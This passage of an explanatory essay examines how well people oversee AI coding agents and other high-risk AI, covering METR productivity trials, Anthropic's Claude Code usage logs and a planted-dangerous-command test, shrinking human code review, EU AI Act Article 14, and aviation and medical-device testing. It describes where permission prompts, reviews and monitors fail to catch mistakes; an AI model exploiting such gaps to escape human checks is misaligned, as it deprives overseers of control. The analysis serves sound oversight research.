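2. **Permission.** In its original default setting, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, the agent asks before it changes a file or runs a command. She can approve each request, allow some commands permanently or turn the requests off.
3. **Interruption.** She can stop the agent while it is working.
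4. **Review.** She can read and test the finished changes. In a team, she then usually opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the shared code, and a colleague may review it before merging it.

A user who approves everything at the second point may still read the result carefully at the fourth, so no single count measures how closely she supervises the agent.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

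*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of earlier tools, run between February and June 2025 by Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 participants were programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to work without AI.

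| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time taken | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measurement | +19% | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the slowdown may have been small. But the 20% time saving that programmers believed they had achieved is far outside the interval.

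The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they were wrong about what the tool contributed, perhaps because nobody did the same task with and without it and could compare. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which may have made the time seem shorter.

The programmers supervised the AI carefully, accepting less than 44% of its suggestions and spending about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. If speed is the measure of success, they still over-relied on it, because they chose it for tasks they would have finished sooner alone. Knowingly giving up some speed for easier work would not have been a mistake, but these programmers thought the AI was making their work both faster and easier.

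### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part before, the estimated change in task time with AI was −18% (interval −38% to +9%). For the 47 new participants, it was −4% (interval −15% to +9%). METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

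The tools had become too popular for the design to work. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which the coin toss ruled out AI. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken.

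METR expects that the missing people and tasks would have shown larger gains, which would make its estimates too low. This is plausible, but it depends partly on the programmers' own sense of where AI helps most, which was badly wrong on average in 2025. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusted for the missing tasks and people and estimated a 20% speed-up, using assumptions its author deliberately chose to favour a high figure.

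METR is considering other designs, including paying people more for short, intensive experiments, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and assigning each person to work either with or without AI throughout. The last design would prevent participants from withholding individual tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would still stay away, and the experiment would compare 57 people rather than 800 tasks.

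The slowdown measured in 2025 is over. By July 2026, Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that agents had more than doubled a researcher's output there. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. It is unknown whether programmers still misjudge the effect of their tools, because METR's second report does not compare participants' beliefs with its measurements.

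### What people do as they gain experience

Usage logs avoid METR's recruitment problem because the people in them are already working with the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, using a privacy-preserving tool. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions increased too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

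Anthropic concludes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, put less weight on the increase in interruptions, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners.

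The same figures could mean that people become less careful. Suppose an experienced user interrupts 90 turns in 1,000, and the agent makes a serious mistake in 80 of them.

| User | Interruptions | Interruptions that stop a mistake | Mistakes missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Lax | 90 | 16 | 64 | 20% |

These two users look the same in a log that only counts interruptions. People often interrupt for reasons unrelated to mistakes. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic gives these shares for all users combined, so we can't tell from them whether experienced people interrupt for better reasons.

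Interruptions also replace beginners' refusals of permission requests, which stop the agent but are not counted in the comparison. Anthropic later reported that users refuse 3% of these requests. If a turn involved five requests and refusals were independent, a user would refuse at least one in about 14% of turns. A user who switches to automatic approval no longer makes those refusals, so she could intervene less overall even as her interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns.

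Whether people intervene more or less often doesn't settle the question either. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats that fall as good news and the rise in customers' interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but Anthropic supports only the first with a measure of success.

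Some of the pattern may have nothing to do with learning. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. People who distrust the agent are also unlikely to become heavy users, so the rise in automatic approval may partly reflect their absence from the experienced group. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

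To tell skilled supervision from laxity, the logs would need at least the following:

- **Whether the agent was right**, including in the turns that nobody interrupted. Without those turns, testers cannot count the mistakes that people missed.
- **What the user looked at** before she approved or ignored a step, and for how long.
- **Every kind of intervention**, including refused requests and corrections made after the agent finished.
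- **The difficulty and risk of each task**, so that testers compare like with like.
- **The same people over time**, including those who later stopped using the agent.

The first item is the hardest to get, but a random sample would be enough. If independent programmers examined 1,000 turns and found 80 serious mistakes, they could estimate what share of them users caught, to within about 11 percentage points. Anthropic's privacy rules prevent its researchers from inspecting the sessions by hand, so they had Claude, the model behind the agent, classify them. If Claude missed a mistake while writing the code, it may miss it again when classifying the session.

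A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people examines whether people without formal coding training can direct an agent successfully. A measure of success for each session is a step towards the data needed here, but the data would also have to show which faults the user had a chance to catch, because an agent can succeed without any supervision.

### A planted fault

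Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did a coding job in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, so the right answer was to refuse. Only 143 testers (13.6%; 95% interval roughly 12% to 16%) refused the command. The others would have let it run, although the experimenters had made sure that nothing dangerous happened.

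Testers who saw the command early refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more requests. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all requests, barely less than the later testers did, which suggests that those testers were hardly reading the requests. Anthropic doesn't state whether the timing of the command was randomized. If it wasn't, the later group may have included more people who click through requests quickly, and fatigue would explain only part of the drop.

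This is far better evidence of over-reliance than Anthropic's finding that users approve 97% of permission requests. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything by reflex. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it contains a mistake.

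The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, so real users may do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check by default, and it benefits commercially if customers let the agent run for longer. The experiment does show that permission requests are a poor safeguard when there are many of them, but it does not test Anthropic's earlier claim that experienced people watch the agent and step in when necessary. To test that, experimenters would have to plant the fault in sessions with automatic approval and count how many people interrupt.

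### Review after the agent has finished

In a company, a colleague's review is another chance to catch a mistake. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active programmer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

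The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% by the end, up from about 19%. If all these figures have roughly the same starting point, every 100 pull requests became 310, and the number without human review rose from 11 to 99. The number with a reviewer's comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so reviewers commented on more pull requests but could not keep pace with the increase.

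Other studies of how people review AI-written code seem to conflict. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI received no explicit review before closing. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those written by humans. A study by He and colleagues also found about 9% more comments on AI-authored pull requests than on others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

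These comparisons can miss a decline in review that affects all code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people at 224 organisations reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But comments per thousand lines fell sharply for both, and by June 2026 were at 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with AI and 46% for those without. Longer pull requests may explain part of this. At He and colleagues' company, the median grew from 35 to 61 lines, which would by itself cut comments per line to 57% of the earlier level if reviewers wrote as many per pull request as before. But the same reviewers handle both kinds of code, so a large increase in AI-written changes also leaves them less time for human-written ones, which makes human-written code from the same period a poor control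 group.

### What a flat revert rate shows

Although pull requests received less review, the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly at He and colleagues' company. The share that reviewers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The lost reviews may have been catching few problems.

A revert happens only if a change is faulty, review misses the fault, and someone later notices it and decides to undo the change. If d is the share of pull requests with a serious fault, c the share of those faults that review catches, and n the share of the rest that lead to a revert, then:

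revert rate = d × (1 − c) × n

The following invented figures all give the same rate.

| Situation | d | c | n | Revert rate | Faulty changes left in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 60% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Better code, weaker review | 5% | 20% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Same code, weaker review, fewer faults noticed | 10% | 20% | 25% | 2% | 6% |

In the second situation, the agents write better code and the company can safely review less. In the third, three times as many faulty changes stay in the product. Less review could itself lower n, because people who have never read the code may take longer to trace a failure to it. Automated reviewers could also have kept c at 60%, in which case human review has decreased without any loss.

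He and colleagues interpret their data only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They point out that reverts miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. They also found that in the week after merging an AI-authored pull request, programmers opened more bug fixes (by 5.3 percentage points) but also more new features (by 4.8 points), so they seem to have been busier in general. Most of the AI-authored code dates from the last months of the study, so slow-acting faults had little time to appear. A count of reverts also does not show whether a reverted change had received a careful review, a silent approval or no human review.

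The company could find out by randomly assigning low-risk pull requests, half to a human reviewer and half only to the automated one. It would need about 3,800 pull requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. Its programmers opened about 7,000 pull requests a month on average over the study, so the experiment would take a month or two if most were low-risk. An independent search for faults in both groups would also reveal those that never led to a revert.

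### Monitoring after release as a test

Monitoring after release lets testers observe rare failures without staging them. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would appear about 100 times in a million, among people who have used the system for months and whose own work is at stake. METR (2026), in a note on surveys of AI users, describes such evidence as plentiful and relatively cheap, but warns that it usually suffers from selection effects and is "often hard to reason about".

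One reason is that the right answers are missing, and another is that there is no control group. If people approve more actions after an update, they may have grown careless, or they may have noticed that the agent improved. A developer could find out which by giving the update to a random half of its users first and auditing a sample from each half. Online services can do this easily, but planting faults in customers' real work would require their consent, and those who agree may become more watchful.

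Independent analysts also need access to the data. Anthropic analysed the logs of its own product and chose what to publish. The company that He and colleagues studied shared its records but took no part in the analysis. This is a better arrangement, but the data remain private, so other researchers cannot check the results.

Monitoring also finds problems only after users have encountered them. In aviation or medicine, the first recorded failures may already have injured someone. The delay is easier to tolerate in programming, because people can test code before they release it and can often undo a bad change. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

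## The EU AI Act and the regulators of aircraft and medical devices

Developers could release coding agents without first showing that programmers were able to supervise them. The European Union's AI Act is stricter about systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Article 14 requires developers, whom the Act calls providers, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It covers many of the problems in the previous sections, including over-reliance, but does not specify a test. Providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have to work out what evidence would show that oversight is effective.

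### Article 14, clause by clause

The article's fourth paragraph lists five things that the person overseeing a system must be "enabled" to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a program ranks job applications and recommends whom to interview, and a recruiter makes the final decision.

Under point (a), the recruiter must be able to understand what the program can and cannot do and to notice when it malfunctions. A tester could ask recruiters how often the program is right about different kinds of applicant, such as people with foreign degrees, and compare their answers with its actual success rate. The tester could also make the program malfunction, for example by having it ignore the second page of every CV, and count how many recruiters notice. The main difficulty is deciding when the program is right, because a company never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have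 done. A panel of experienced recruiters could judge the applicants, but its members may disagree. Article 14 also does not state how accurate a recruiter's beliefs about the program must be.

Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. The recruiter must be able to "remain aware" of this tendency. A provider could satisfy this wording with a training video and a short quiz, but people who know about a danger may still succumb to it, as some of Volvo's trained drivers did.

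A better test would measure the bias itself. Suppose recruiters working alone reject 20% of well-qualified applicants, but reject 45% when the program wrongly recommends rejection. The program's advice accounts for 25 percentage points. Without the 20% baseline, a tester would attribute all 45 points to the advice. About 55 decisions in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, if the decisions are independent. The Act does not require such a test or specify how much bias is acceptable.

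Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider the awareness requirement hard to enforce. They also object that it falls mainly on providers, although the context in which people use a system contributes to automation bias. For example, a provider may test its program with recruiters who read ten applications an hour, while a deployer expects its staff to read a hundred.

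Point (c), the correct interpretation of the output, is easier to test because there is usually a right answer. If the program gives an applicant a score of 80, the recruiter might think that the applicant has an 80% chance of succeeding in the job, ranks above 80% of the others or meets 80% of the listed requirements. A few multiple-choice questions would show which of these the recruiter believes. However, there is no pass mark, and a correct interpretation helps little if the score itself is unreliable.

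Under point (d), the recruiter must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or to decide not to use the program at all. The provider can demonstrate that the controls work, and the deployer can show that the recruiter is allowed to use them, but neither is evidence that she will use them when she should. Every tester in Anthropic's experiment could refuse the planted command, but few did. The best evidence would be the share of wrong recommendations that recruiters override and the share of right ones they accept. Both may depend on the deployer's rules, since a recruiter who has to justify every override in writing will probably override less often.

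Point (e) requires a stop button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state. Engineers can verify that the button works by pressing it at every stage of the program's work and checking, for example, that no rejection letters go out afterwards. These checks don't measure whether the overseer would press it in time. If a fault does harm after ten seconds, and she needs six seconds to notice it and five to decide, she will press the button too late even if it works perfectly.

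The fifth paragraph adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration and border authorities. How much the second person helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, the pair will confirm 9%. But suppose half the false matches are obvious and half are close lookalikes, and each reviewer confirms 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the lookalikes. Each reviewer's average is still 30%, but the pair now confirms 13%. If the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict, the figure may be higher still. Testers would therefore have to assess reviewers in pairs.

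### Postponed duties and late standards

Article 14 was due to start applying in August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed this. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows no change to the article.

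The Commission proposed the delay partly because standards were late. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, has been drafting standards for the Act, including one on human oversight. If the EU publishes the reference of such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. If the oversight standard specified an experiment, a sample size and a pass mark, it could turn a research method into an accepted way to show compliance. But providers would get the same legal protection from a standard that specified only documents and controls, without having to show that anyone can oversee their systems.

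The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guideline on human oversight, but following national guidance does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a European standard does.

For most uses in Annex III, no outside body has to inspect the system before it goes on sale. The provider assesses its own compliance and keeps technical documentation, which must include an assessment of the human oversight measures. Authorities can ask for these documents later. Until a standard exists, the provider can choose how to test oversight and what score counts as a pass.

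### From checklists to experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper from April 2025, describes ways such testing might develop, ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure how effective oversight is in a high-risk application.

An inspector might use a checklist to confirm that the system has a stop button and that the instructions describe its known limits. Two inspectors would probably give the same answers, and a small company could afford the assessment. But the ranking program could pass every item even if recruiters accepted all of its mistakes. An experiment would expose that problem, though it costs more and has to use particular recruiters, applications and working conditions. A provider might have to repeat it after an update or for a deployer with a different workload.

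Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. Regulators could apply the same principle to the evidence they require. For a low-risk use, a checklist and a comprehension test might be enough. For a system that can do serious harm, the provider could also plant errors and test people under the deployer's normal workload. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to the state of research on automation bias, which would let the required evidence improve as the research does.

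What Article 14 requires depends largely on the meaning of "enabled". On a narrow reading, the recruiter is enabled to override the program if it has an override button and she knows how to use it. Article 14 then requires only design features and information, which a provider can document without watching anyone use the system. On a broader reading, people are enabled only if most of them manage to override wrong recommendations in realistic conditions.

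The narrow reading is practical because a provider controls the design but not how a deployer trains its staff or how much time it gives them, and it would be hard to hold a provider responsible for a careless recruiter. But Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and it is hard to see how a list of features could establish that. Article 9, on risk management, also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they define in advance. These could reasonably include a threshold for oversight, such as a minimum share of wrong recommendations that recruiters catch. As long as providers choose their own thresholds, however, two similar programs could pass at very different levels of safety.

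A proposed standard in the United States might supply a common procedure. *Proposed Standard* (2025), from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), announced a plan for an American national standard on testing and evaluating human-AI systems, especially in high-risk applications. HFES is accredited to develop such standards. A working group has been developing an initial method and measures for AI that people use in realistic conditions. Even if the standard succeeds, a regulator would still have to adopt it and decide what result is good enough.

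### Aviation: a teammate in Europe, a tool in America

Aircraft and car makers do not have to comply with Article 14 directly. For aviation, the Act instead amends the EU's basic aviation law, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning the high-risk requirements into aviation rules. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust an AI system too much or too little and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It advises authorities to ask applicants whether the role they expect people to play is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

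EASA classifies AI by its relationship with the user. Level 1 systems assist her, Level 2 systems make decisions or act under her oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA further divides Level 2 into cooperation, in which the division of tasks is fixed in advance, and collaboration, in which the pilot and the system share information about the situation and can reassign tasks as they go. The objectives for collaboration include the following:

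- **HF-04:** ask the user to cross-check a decision when procedures require it, and leave her time to intervene.
- **HF-05:** recognise when her strategy is worse than an available alternative, and argue for the alternative.
- **HF-07:** detect poor decisions that she makes under time pressure, then alert and assist her.
- **HF-09:** change the division of tasks during the operation, or accept a change.

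These objectives are far more specific than Article 14, and the paper suggests "anticipated means of compliance" for them. For HF-07, the system should recognise a time-critical situation from signs such as the phase of flight or stress in the user's voice, find a better option and present it early enough for the user to act. The paper adds, sensibly, that one can judge a decision only by the information available to the person who made it. But the description of HF-07 does not specify how many pilots should take part in a test, how many poor decisions the system must catch or how many false alarms it may raise.

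A test of HF-05 or HF-07 should also include cases in which the system is wrong. Suppose the system objects to 100 of a pilot's decisions and has a better alternative in 80 of them. She accepts 90% of the better alternatives and 70% of the 20 worse ones, so the system improves 72 decisions and spoils 14. This is a good result unless a spoiled decision does, on average, more than about five times the harm that an improved one prevents. A demonstration that used only the 80 better alternatives would miss the 14 spoiled decisions.

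The concept paper's advice on explanations has a similar problem. EASA considers an explanation relevant if it lets the user assess whether the system's decision is appropriate. Testers can easily check this by showing pilots a mixture of good and bad decisions, with and without explanations. But the paper also suggests adapting the amount of detail to the user's trust, since someone who trusts the system may accept less. A user who trusts the system too much would then get less of the information that could correct that trust.

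EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Until formal rules exist, EASA can apply the objectives to individual certification projects through a document called a Certification Review Item. An applicant may therefore agree on a suitable test with EASA, but later applicants cannot automatically rely on that agreement.

The formal rules began with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to the different parts of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, NPA 2025-07 would initially limit how critical an AI function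 may be and would exclude safety-related systems that keep learning in service. Excluding these systems would avoid the problem of a success rate that changes while the pilot is using the system, although updates could still change it between flights.

*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows that over-reliance moved from the ethics objectives to the human-factors part of the framework. This could lead to better evidence, because human-factors specialists can observe over-reliance in a simulator, while an ethics assessment is more likely to consist of written answers. According to EASA, the rulemaking plan also lists the regulations on aircrew and on air traffic controllers' licences among those it concerns. These regulations matter because they cover training, which shapes what people expect of a system.

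In their joint position on AI, the European and global pilots' associations also ask for attention to calibrated trust (ECA & IFALPA, 2025). They hold that AI must support pilots and not replace them, a view in which their members have an obvious interest.

In June 2026 EASA published a draft of the concept paper's third issue, which adds Level 3, and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In some Level 3 operations the user would be elsewhere or absent. The 2024 paper gives the example of one person on the ground who manages several uncrewed aircraft and overrides them only when needed. This arrangement relies heavily on the person's ability to override the aircraft but gives them little practice at it. Testers would have to find out whether the person still notices when to intervene after hours of not having to.

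The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, treats AI as a tool and warns against describing it as a person, because this could blur who is responsible and give pilots false expectations of how it will fail. The roadmap says AI can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot", whereas EASA's concept paper gives a virtual co-pilot in single-pilot operations as an example of collaboration. The FAA also deliberately avoids mentioning trust in AI in the roadmap, but it insists that pilots need a solid understanding of how automation works and malfunctions, so it keeps the central idea of calibrated trust without using the term.

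EASA is writing new objectives for human-AI teams, while the FAA would handle problems between people and automation under its existing human-factors rules unless AI introduces a risk that other automation does not. The seven research areas in the FAA's roadmap concern matters such as unexpected behaviour, formal methods and monitoring software while it runs, and none is about how crews use AI.

The FAA has good reasons for its approach. A late warning causes a pilot the same problem whether the delay came from a neural network or a conventional program, and aviation has decades of experience with automation. But the existing rules allowed Boeing to rely on untested assumptions about pilots' response times. Neural networks can also respond differently to situations that look similar, which could well be the kind of additional risk for which the FAA allows an exception.

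Like EASA, the FAA is starting with individual projects and recording the criteria for each in an issue paper. It planned to turn stable policies for particular uses into position papers by early 2026 but gave no date for the advisory circulars that would provide more general guidance. It advises companies to begin with less critical functions. This limits harm while engineers learn, but pilots may learn little from using a minor function about how they would respond if a major one failed.

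### Medical devices: 15 people per user group

Medical devices have the nearest thing to an accepted method. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects manufacturers of many devices to show that their intended users can operate them safely. Its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, describes a validation test that works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer identifies the critical tasks, which are those where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm.
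2. It recruits people who represent the device's users, with at least 15 from each distinct group. For an infusion pump used in hospitals and at home, these might be nurses and patients.
3. Participants receive the training that real users would get, with a break before the test so that they have time to forget some of it.
4. They carry out the critical tasks in realistic conditions, without help. Testers record mistakes, near-mistakes and difficulties, and ask participants about them afterwards.
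5. The manufacturer looks for the cause of each problem, decides whether a change in design would reduce the risk, and tests again if it makes an important change.

This kind of test has several advantages over a checklist. The participants are not engineers who know the device, they use it instead of giving opinions about it, and they perform the tasks where mistakes matter most. The regulator also recognises the procedure. There is no fixed maximum error rate, so reviewers consider what went wrong, how serious it could be and whether the manufacturer could reasonably have prevented it.

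Fifteen people are enough to find common mistakes. By the calculation in the first section, a mistake that 10% of people make has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9^15) of appearing at least once among 15 independent users.

| Share of users who make the mistake | Chance of seeing it with 15 users | Chance of seeing it with 300 users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 54% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 14% | 95% |
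| 0.1% | 1.5% | 26% |

If a pump has ten separate faults and each misleads 10% of users, the test will on average reveal about eight of them. Correcting those eight makes the pump much safer, even though the manufacturer has not measured any of the error rates precisely. Such a small sample can be useful because the test is meant to find faults, and a single mistake can be enough to reveal that two buttons look too similar.

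A test with 15 participants is poor evidence that a mistake is rare. If none of them makes the mistake, the 95% upper bound on the share of users who would make it is still 18%. Adding a second group of 15 helps little if the two groups, such as nurses and patients, make different mistakes, because each group then needs its own estimate.

For high-risk AI, the procedure would suit some parts of Article 14 better than others. A test with fifteen recruiters could show whether a score is easy to misread, whether people can find the stop button and whether they understand the instructions, because many people are likely to run into such interface faults in their first session. The procedure would be less informative about automation bias, because recruiters who are new to the program and know that somebody is watching will probably check it more carefully than they would in their everyday work.

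### Trust that changes after the test

Suppose a hospital uses a program that misreads 2% of scans, and a clinician catches every error in the results she checks. In her first week she checks 95% of the results, so one scan in 1,000 ends with an uncorrected error. Six months later, after a long run of correct results, she checks only 60%, and uncorrected errors have risen to eight in 1,000, although neither the program nor the interface has changed.

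A validation test with new users would measure something close to the first figure. Testing 300 users instead of 15 would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the second figure. Staging many errors in one session would not help either, because it would put the clinician on her guard.

Testers could measure the change by planting one error for each clinician in two similar groups, one in its first week and the other after six months of use. If 95% of the first group and 60% of the second would catch the error, about 22 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the decline. A smaller decline, from 95% to 85%, would require about 140 in each group. A group of 22 is not much larger than the sample in the FDA's guidance, so the main obstacle to finding a large change is the six-month wait rather than the number of people.

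The wait is awkward for a regulator that must decide before a product goes on sale. The regulator could approve the product for limited use and require the second test later, as long as the manufacturer does not replace the program in the meantime. Hospitals would have to cooperate, because the manufacturer cannot reproduce six months of their daily work in a laboratory. They would also need a second person who knows about each planted error and can remove it before it affects a patient.
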